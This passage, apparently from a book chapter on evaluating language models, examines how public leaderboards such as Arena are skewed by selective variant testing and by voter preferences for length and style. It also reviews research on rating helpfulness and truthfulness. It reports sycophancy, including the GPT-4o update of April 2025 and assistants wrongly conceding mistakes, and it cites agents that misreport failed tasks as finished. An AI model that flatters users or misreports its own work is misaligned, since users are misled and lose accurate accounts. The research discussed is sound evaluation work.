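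The researchers chose the two votes for their effect, and removing votes at random is much less disruptive. When they removed a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials. Arena also publishes a ranking in which models can share a place if their confidence intervals overlap. That ranking was more stable, but removing 29 votes still changed which models shared first place.

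In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, cautions against assuming that a leader chosen by two or three votes will consistently outperform the others in use. When the leaders are nearly tied, the result mainly shows that a winner can't be identified from the data. The choice between them may also matter little to users. A lead of 2 Elo points, for example, means an expected win rate of 50.3%, and distinguishing that from an even split would take more than 100,000 independent comparisons of the two models. The result does not cast doubt on large gaps, such as the one between GPT-4 and Vicuna-13b.

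## Repeated testing and public voting leaderboards

Repeated testing can bias a test set's scores even if the developer never trains on its prompts. As with validation prompts, keeping the highest-scoring of several model versions favors lucky versions as well as good ones. Public leaderboards are especially vulnerable to this because companies compete on them and may test many versions before publishing one. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena.

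### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose a developer has several variants of a model that are all equally good. Votes give each one an Elo score with a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes against equally strong opponents. If the developer publishes the highest score, it will on average be too high by this much:

| Variants tested | Average excess of the highest score (Elo points) |
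|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

A model rated 20 points too high looks as if it would win 52.9% of comparisons with an equally good model.

Real variants also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest of 27 measured scores will be about 45 points above the variants' average. About 36 of those points are a real advantage and 9 are luck. Fresh votes on the chosen variant would remove the 9 points but leave the other 36, however many votes the same public cast. Those 36 points might still not hold for other people or other uses, since they may come from a style that these voters happen to like.

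These figures assume that the developer prepares every variant in advance. A developer who adjusts the model after each result can gradually fit it to the quirks of the test set. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to limit this. The developer can access the test set only through a program, which compares each test result with the same measurement on the training data. If the two roughly agree, the program reports only the training result. If they differ, it reports the test result with random noise added, but only a limited number of times. The developer can then check many ideas while learning little about individual test items.

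A voting site has a simpler defense, because it can collect new prompts and votes after the developer has chosen a variant.

### How Arena works

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor writes a prompt, two models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site hides the models' names until the visitor votes, and Arena counts only votes cast while the names are hidden. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a released model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it appears on the leaderboard.

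Unlike the contractors who rated InstructGPT, Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so they know what they wanted. But Arena doesn't screen or train them as OpenAI did its labelers, and some may vote dishonestly. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that voting sites like Arena could be manipulated if they lack bot protection and other defenses. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

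In March 2026, Arena also began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and in May it started counting the votes. These chats contain longer and harder prompts. The votes from them were biased toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added terms to its Bradley–Terry model to correct for both biases.

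By June 2026, the Arena site had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations and had over 10 million visitors a month, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena has annualized revenue of $100 million from selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

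This business creates a conflict of interest, because Arena ranks AI models and earns money from AI developers. When it announced an earlier investment under its former name, LMArena (2026) listed OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers it works with, and it ranks models from all three. This is not evidence that Arena favors its customers, but it makes it more important to have rules that outsiders can check.

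### Private testing

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined how much they did this. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Between January and March 2025, the researchers used a program to collect about 5,800 comparisons from the site. The program asked each pair of anonymous models who they were and who had trained them. If a model consistently named one company, the researchers attributed it to that company. They then asked a question likely to produce a tie, such as what the capital of England is, so that their votes would not disturb the rankings.

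They found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. Some attributions could be wrong, because models sometimes misidentify themselves, and the researchers could not identify the makers of 14 more variants. The three months also coincided with Meta's preparations to release Llama 4, so the counts probably exaggerate how much more Meta tests than its competitors do.

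A company could test many variants, see the results privately and publish only its favorite. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing 20 variants raised the highest score by about 50 points on average, though a summary elsewhere in the paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the original simulation drew scores from normal distributions with an arbitrary spread. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect would shrink toward zero as new votes came in.

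If the variants are equally good, the disagreement is small. With 3,000 votes each, their scores have a standard error of 6.3 points, and the highest of 50 scores is on average about 14 points too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts this excess at 18 points because it uses an approximation that overestimates it. The much larger gains in the simulation come mainly from assuming that the variants differ in quality.

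LMArena argued that any sizable gain must therefore reflect a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. That is reasonable for visitors choosing among released models, but it does not help a competitor that had fewer chances to test variants. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company with weaker models on average overtook a stronger rival by publishing the best of several variants while the rival submitted only one.

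The researchers also tested repeated submission on the real site by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. The 17-point gap is consistent with noise, since two identical copies with intervals of about 21 points on either side would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company can exploit this noise by submitting a model twice and publishing the higher score.

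Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it was probably real. Small changes in score can move a model several places because many models have similar scores, which is also why removing two votes could change Arena's leader.

### Who knew about private testing

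Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena replied that it had published the policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. According to the paper, however, Cohere had never submitted private variants before the researchers' experiments.

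In the March 2024 post, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, publicly said that it worked with developers of open and commercial models on "preview testing" before release. Developers may not have known, however, that they could test dozens of variants at once. In its reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every developer to test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy was not clear about this.

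### Unequal access to data

Companies that serve their own models to Arena receive every prompt that visitors send to those models. Developers whose models are run by another company often have to use public data or ask Arena for 20% of the conversations involving their models. Having more variants also brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

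Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and nonprofit laboratories.

Part of the difference comes from how often Arena shows each model. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in about 34% of the comparisons that the researchers collected, while the maximum for Reka, a startup, was 3.3%. These figures exaggerate the usual gap through the same selection effect that inflates leaderboard scores. Each is the highest daily rate for any of a company's models, so a company with many models had more chances at a high figure. The daily rates also often came from only 100 to 200 comparisons.

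LMArena explained that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several such models. This may be a good reason, but those companies still receive more data. Under its present policy, LMArena usually gives all released models an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments. It still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help improve those models.

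Arena also stops showing older models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost disappeared from comparisons by spring 2025, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The share of inactive models was modestly higher among models with downloadable weights (about 88%) and fully open-source models (89%) than among proprietary ones (80%).

Retiring models from a leaderboard can distort the ranking because visitors' prompts change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A retired model's score reflects only the older prompts. To test the effect, Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two types of task, starting mostly with the first type and then shifting to the second. Model B, for example, beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second. Retiring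 D halfway through changed the order of all the models.

Arena says it reweights votes so that showing some models more often does not bias the scores. But reweighting cannot show how a retired model would do on prompts it never answered.

### Training for the leaderboard

Arena's visitors often repeat prompts, which makes the site easier to train for. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations (one prompt and one answer) that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Counting near-duplicates raised this to 9%. Across the whole collection, removing duplicates eliminated an average of about 20% of each month's prompts.

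A company that has last month's prompts therefore already has some of the prompts visitors will submit next month. It also learns what kinds of questions visitors ask, and this may matter more than having the exact prompts.

The researchers tested the benefit by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times. They kept the amount of training the same but varied how much of the data came from Arena. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a published set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's visitors had written. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, served as a check on whether the model had improved elsewhere:

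| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 points, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes as a gain of 112% relative to the starting rate. The MMLU score fell slightly.

LMArena replied that this result came from a fixed test and a model judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and so did not show what would happen with human voters on the live site. This is a fair limit on the claim. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its model rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overstate the gain for a model trained on data that resembles the test.

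Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the margin of error with 500 prompts is only about four points. It is harder to tell whether the model improved only on Arena's prompts or at open-ended conversation in general. MMLU scores can't show which, because practice at conversation probably wouldn't teach a model academic facts. Human raters comparing the three versions on open-ended prompts from another source would have been a better test.

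Arena's prompts differ from those of many businesses. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis of 33,000 released conversations, which included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out tasks such as summarizing a long report. Even a real improvement in answering Arena's prompts may therefore be of little use to a company that needs a model for such work.

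### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. A version of it had already taken second place on Arena, after Meta tested 27 private variants there, by Singh and colleagues' count. The version that ranked second was an experimental model that Meta had customized to appeal to human voters, and it was different from the one people could download.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons so that the public could examine the answers and votes. It also added the downloadable version to the site and promised to change its policy.

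The high score was misleading mainly because it belonged to an experimental model and not the one on offer. Luck in a small sample was not the main problem. Visitors may really have preferred the experimental model's answers, so it could have kept its high score through any number of new votes. New votes correct for luck only if they are cast on the model that people will use.

Arena adjusts its main scores for some stylistic features, but a company can customize a model to please voters in ways the adjustments miss.

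### What Arena has changed

In its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, LMArena said it planned to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The rule that took effect in September 2025 is broader but less exact. Arena now labels the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as preliminary until it has collected "enough" new votes.

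Other rules deal with mismatches like the one with Maverick. A company can have a score published up to two weeks before a model's general release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can test the released version. These rules were in place by April 2026, when they appeared in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended.

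Arena's current policy still allows private selection. Companies can test several variants of an unreleased model, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before testing ends. Only models that are already public must complete the test and have their scores published. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to permanently publish every variant's score, strictly limit the number of variants each company could test and disclose how many each had tested. The policy requires none of these, and its only stated limit is the capacity of Arena's system.

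How well the preliminary label works depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. Suppose the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants has 1,200 votes and a score that is 20 points too high. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes and keeps the old ones, the excess falls to about 7.5 points on average. If it discards the old votes, the average excess disappears immediately, but the score is less precise until more votes arrive. Recalculating scores this way is practical, since Arena did so in July 2026, when it updated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to include only votes from that month onward.

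In the meantime, publishing the number of variants tested would let readers estimate how much of a new model's lead might be luck. They would still need results from other raters and prompts to find out whether the company had picked the best model or only the one that Arena's visitors liked most.

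## Rating helpfulness

Raters judge an answer's helpfulness by whether it follows the instruction, keeps to any stated limits and serves the user's purpose. Suppose a user writes, "Explain how vaccines work in two paragraphs or less, for my daughter's school project." Any rater can check that the answer is about vaccines and count its paragraphs. But they can't be sure it suits the daughter, because the user doesn't give her age or describe the assignment.

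Ouyang and colleagues expected a helpful model to infer the task when a prompt only implied it through a pattern, such as a series of questions and answers with the last answer missing. They also found that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Such an answer follows the instruction and breaks no stated limit, so a rater will mark it down only if they consider what the user wanted.

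### What users and hired raters can each judge

A study of a voice assistant gives some idea of how far a hired rater's judgment can differ from the user's. Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, analyzed 30,000 conversations with TWIZ-v2, which guides people through recipes and home projects on Amazon's Alexa devices. Users could rate each conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. The researchers picked 100 rated conversations, 20 at each score, and had three annotators read the transcripts and rate them from the user's perspective. Counting scores of 3 or more as positive, they found:

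| | Correlation | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with one another | 0.70 | 80% | 0.59 |
| Annotators with users | 0.24 | 61% | 0.22 |

Labeling every conversation positive would have matched the users' opinions 60% of the time. The annotators' agreement with one another did not show how poorly they were guessing those opinions.

Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter annotators, who gave an average score of 2.7, compared with 3.4 from users. But 3.4 is the average for all rated conversations. The annotators rated a sample with 20 conversations at each user score, so the users' average for that sample was 3.0, and a gap of 0.3 seems too small to explain such low agreement. The annotators may have lacked information that was not in the transcript, such as whether a recipe appealed to the user. The users' ratings are also an imperfect standard, because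 only about one conversation in six received one and the scores clustered at 1 and 5.

Users know why they asked, what they already understand and which compromises they would accept, and they can try out the advice. Hired raters can compare several answers to the same prompt, apply the same criteria to each and take time over the details. They also have less personal interest in hearing that the user is right. Testers can give raters some of the user's knowledge by asking users to write down their purpose along with the prompt.

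### Length, formatting and tone

Both kinds of rater can respond to features of an answer that have little to do with its content. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes collected during ordinary chats on the company's platform. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its competitor won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The remaining comparisons were probably mostly ties. A difference of 2,000 tokens is more than a thousand words, so some of the shorter answers may have left out something important.

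Users also preferred answers with richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a wait with more careful thought.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* uses a language model to classify the tone of answers on Arena's site. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. When Arena adjusted its scores for tone, emoji and other features of style, the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking.

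### Style control on Chatbot Arena

This adjustment extends a method called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(A) − θ(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

P is the probability that model A's answer beats model B's, and θ is a model's strength, as before. The four z terms measure how much the answers differ in length and in their numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each γ measures how strongly the corresponding difference affects the vote. The regression estimates every θ and γ together from all the votes. It can separate a model's strength from its style because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others.

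To calculate each z, LMSYS starts with the relative difference:

(amount in A's answer − amount in B's answer) / (amount in A's answer + amount in B's answer)

A 20-token difference between answers of 500 and 520 tokens gives about 0.02, while the same difference between answers of 20 and 40 tokens gives 0.33. LMSYS then rescales the features so that their coefficients are comparable:

| Feature | Coefficient with all four features | Coefficient without length |
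|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.056 |

Length has by far the largest effect. The formatting coefficients shrink when the regression includes length, because longer answers tend to contain more formatting.

In an invented example, model A typically writes 600 tokens and model B writes 300, with similar formatting. The relative difference is 300/900, or 0.33, which we assume becomes a z of 1 after rescaling. Length then adds 0.249 to the exponent in A's favor, or about 43 Elo points. If the models were equally strong, A would win 56% of the votes. If A actually wins 55%, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model puts A 35 points ahead, but style control puts it 8 points behind, because A won slightly less often than the 56% expected from its extra length alone.

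On the real leaderboard, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh with style control, and Grok-2-mini fell from sixth to eighteenth. Both are smaller versions of their companies' main models, and users had wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high. Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. Length had the largest effect overall, but formatting mattered more for some models. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, while adjusting for formatting alone moved it up eight.

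### When a longer answer is better

Style control can also remove credit a model deserves. A recipe may need numbered steps, and an explanation may be longer because it covers an exception that the shorter one missed. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer to a reasoning problem both longer and more likely to be right. The regression uses votes on answers that differ in many ways, so it cannot separate the effect of length on votes from the effect of better reasoning.

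Loading time raises the same problem. Few people want to wait, so the preference for slower answers may partly reflect the extra reasoning behind them. In Scale AI's data, Claude models with extended reasoning did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, but they fell in the ranking after the adjustment for loading time. The adjustment may have penalized them for reasoning that improved their answers.

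A single coefficient also averages over all kinds of prompt. Extra length could help in a tutorial and annoy someone who asked a yes/no question, but the formula applies the same correction to both.

An experiment would give clearer evidence. Testers could randomly assign raters to see the same text with or without headings and bold type, then compare their votes to measure the effect of formatting. The effect of length is harder to isolate because adding words usually adds content. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of both formatting and length.

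Until such trials settle the matter, the unadjusted score can be read as a prediction of which model people will vote for, and the adjusted score as an estimate of which model they would vote for if the answers had the same length and formatting. The adjusted score is more informative for a developer who plans to limit the length of answers.

### Agreement with the user

People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained on their preferences can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear rather than giving accurate answers or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this behavior in all five assistants they tested. For example, the assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of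 questions.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether human preferences encouraged this, using 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the human choice in 71.3% of held-out comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

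With the other features held equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also improved a response's chances.

Those models are now old, and the analysis did not separate flattery from justified agreement. To separate the two, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. They applied this method to three sets of human preferences: Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which contains judgments by people in five countries.

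| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and occurs largely where agreement is appropriate. Their Chatbot Arena results only partly support this, because the gap in favor of agreeable responses was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 points for invalid claims about morality or relationships. The corresponding gap for invalid claims was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

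This may be because Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so an agreeable answer flatters the voter. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. As with the labelers' bullet points, RLHF can make a model habitually agreeable even if raters only slightly prefer agreement.

### How people rate sycophantic advice

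Experiments can show more directly how agreement affects ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported what they had done or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to endorse the user's actions about as often as leading commercial models did or to be more critical.

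Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats and in the imagined-dispute experiment that varied the reply's style, they also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more willing to return to it. At the same time, the sycophantic replies made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship:

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
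|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying its stated source | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +25% | −10% |

The effects on these beliefs and intentions were similar whether participants thought the reply came from a person or from an AI. A warmer, more human tone made no significant difference either.

In the live chats, nobody independently judged who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to stand firm. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not what they later did. The comparison had no neutral condition, so part of the gap in ratings may come from people disliking the critical replies rather than liking the supportive ones. But a developer who chose between the two chatbots by their ratings would have picked the sycophantic one.

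### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had trained the update with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data.

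Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts. It also did well in A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new model and OpenAI compared their ratings and behavior with those of other users. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy was not on their list of things to check. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B tests liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

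By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good.

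The A/B tests used new prompts and people outside OpenAI's labeling team, but neither precaution corrects for a preference that most users share. The tests also relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. If those ratings favored flattery, training would have made the model more flattering, and the tests would have counted the change as an improvement.

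OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that this was generally true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the query increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Raters who judge answers to isolated prompts would miss this effect.

### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

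Users can like an answer that does them no good, so testers need to measure results separately from satisfaction, which is fairly easy for some tasks. Users of the assistant TWIZ-v2 who completed a recipe or project gave an average rating of 4.17, while those who never started one gave 3.05. But the correlation between completion and rating was only 0.24, so a rating is a weak guide to whether a given user succeeded. TWIZ-v2 tracked the steps users went through on the device, so its completion data doesn't show whether the food was good.

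*Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of voice assistants, found a much closer relationship. People rated conversations in which the assistant had to operate software tools, and the researchers checked how many of the required steps it completed. The correlation between task progress and overall satisfaction was 0.87. This figure seems to compare average results for whole models, which would help explain why it is so much higher, because averaging over many users removes much of the variation in mood and taste. Satisfaction may therefore rank models fairly well by how often they complete a task, even if individual ratings are unreliable. The paper still found exceptions, which it attributes to qualities such as how natural and responsive a conversation felt.

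Users cannot take a failure into account if the model's reply misreports it. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. The agents' final replies misreported the outcome in 45% of one group of failures and 26% of another, so a failed task could look finished. Successful tasks could also leave users dissatisfied. The users were simulated, and real people might notice failures more quickly.

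People's expectations of a model also affect how they rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models. Each person first saw a page describing either the model they would use or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases from sets of initials. GPT-5 scored the results.

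Before using the model, people who had read an exaggerated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. The gap narrowed with use but remained, even though the first group had, on average, used weaker models. The model's true capability significantly affected the quality of the finished work, but the description did not.

Morabito and colleagues then examined what predicted the change in each person's opinion of the model. The table gives standardized coefficients, which show how many standard deviations the opinion changed for each standard deviation of the predictor:

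| Predictor | Change in perceived usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Growth in confidence working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither coefficient for the quality of the work was statistically significant. Quality may still affect ratings, because a person who expected good work and received it would have no reason to change their opinion. The quality scores were also noisy. GPT-5's scores correlated only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better.

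The researchers extend their conclusion to public leaderboards such as Arena, but Arena hides the models' names, which should remove most of this effect unless voters recognize a model by its style. The effect can still influence thumbs ratings in a product, since users know which company's assistant they are using and may have seen its advertising.

Emotional support is harder to rate because a conversation has no finished product to score. For *What Users Cannot See*, GPT-5.6 replied to 2,991 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers measured how much each reply soothed the poster, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the poster's view of what had happened and who was to blame.

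Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend role also increased endorsement by 0.21 standard deviations and led to replies with fewer new perspectives, while the therapist role reduced endorsement by 0.10 standard deviations and led to replies with more of them. Yet 94 ordinary adults who rated a sample of 90 replies found the two roles about equally helpful, giving the friend 2.87 out of 4 and the therapist 2.78.

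The adults often failed to notice endorsement even when the researchers asked them to look for it. By majority vote, they identified 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked (60%, 95% interval 42% to 75%). They did better when endorsement was absent, correctly recognizing 86% of those cases. An overall helpfulness score is therefore a poor way to monitor this behavior.

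The equal helpfulness ratings are weaker evidence of a blind spot. The two roles differed only modestly in endorsement, so even raters who noticed every instance of endorsement might have found the two roles similarly helpful. Endorsement can also be the right response to someone who has been treated badly. The raters judged support for strangers, and the study did not follow the people who received such replies. To find out which style benefits people, researchers would need to assign users to one at random and measure how they feel and act in the following weeks.

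## Rating truthfulness

To judge whether an answer is true, a rater has to compare it with something outside the answer. The table lists the main ways of doing this, starting with the one that asks least of the rater:

| Method | What the rater compares the answer with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source check | A text supplied with the prompt | The text may itself be wrong |
| Set questions | Reference answers written in advance | It covers only a fixed list of questions |
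| Claim-by-claim check | Evidence for each separate claim | It is slow, and it overlooks what the answer leaves out |

Raters can cast a general preference vote without making any of these comparisons, and experiments show that they often accept wrong answers, especially confident ones.

### Checking an answer against a supplied source

A rater can check a summary for closed-domain hallucinations using only the source text, without knowing the subject. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported hallucinations in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs on such tasks, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Raters marked each output yes or no, so one invented date counted the same as a wholly invented paragraph.

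This check measures faithfulness to the source, which is not quite the same as truth. A summary still passes if it repeats an error in the article, but fails if it adds a correct fact from elsewhere.

Raters also disagree when an answer interprets its source. Shin, Matharu and colleagues studied this in *FECT* (2025) at Cresta, a company whose software analyzes customer service conversations. A typical claim was that a customer chose an insurance plan because it covered a specific dentist. The customer never said so directly, but mentioned wanting a particular dentist and then asked to switch plans. When two annotators labeled such claims as factual or not without guidance, their agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.28.

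The researchers then had the annotators check each claim part by part. The annotators first looked in the conversation for the concrete things mentioned in the claim, such as the plan and the dentist. Next they checked descriptive words such as "specific", then words for feelings and choices, and finally the relation between the parts, such as whether the dentist was the reason for the switch. They rated a claim as factual only if every part was correct. With this procedure, kappa rose to 0.58.

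Most of the remaining disagreement was about feelings and causes. For example, the annotators could not agree on whether a customer's concern about a membership card that had not arrived counted as frustration. Kappa reached 0.82 after the researchers removed the ambiguous claims, but the remaining claims were chosen partly because people agreed about them. The published version keeps 410 claims and leaves out 84, or about one in six, although people who use such a product would still see claims like the ones left out.

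Research reports with many citations take more work to rate because the rater has to open each source. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims and accepted a claim as fully supported only if the cited sources supported every part of it. A model judge agreed with them 69% of the time, and in 85% of the disagreements the model had accepted a claim that the researchers had not. Excluding one system whose claims were often hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%, so unclear writing caused some of the disagreement.

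### Judging answers to set questions

If a prompt comes with no source, testers can write the questions and prepare the answers themselves. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. Each question has a set of true reference answers, a set of false ones and a supporting source, so the rater mainly has to recognize which set the model's answer matches. Answers are held to literal truth, so a statement that Libras are friendly counts as false, although an astrologer might accept it.

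An answer is truthful under these rules if it avoids saying anything false. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would therefore score 100%. To prevent this from looking like success, raters also judge whether each answer is informative:

| | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2021 (GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers) | 58% | 21% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% |

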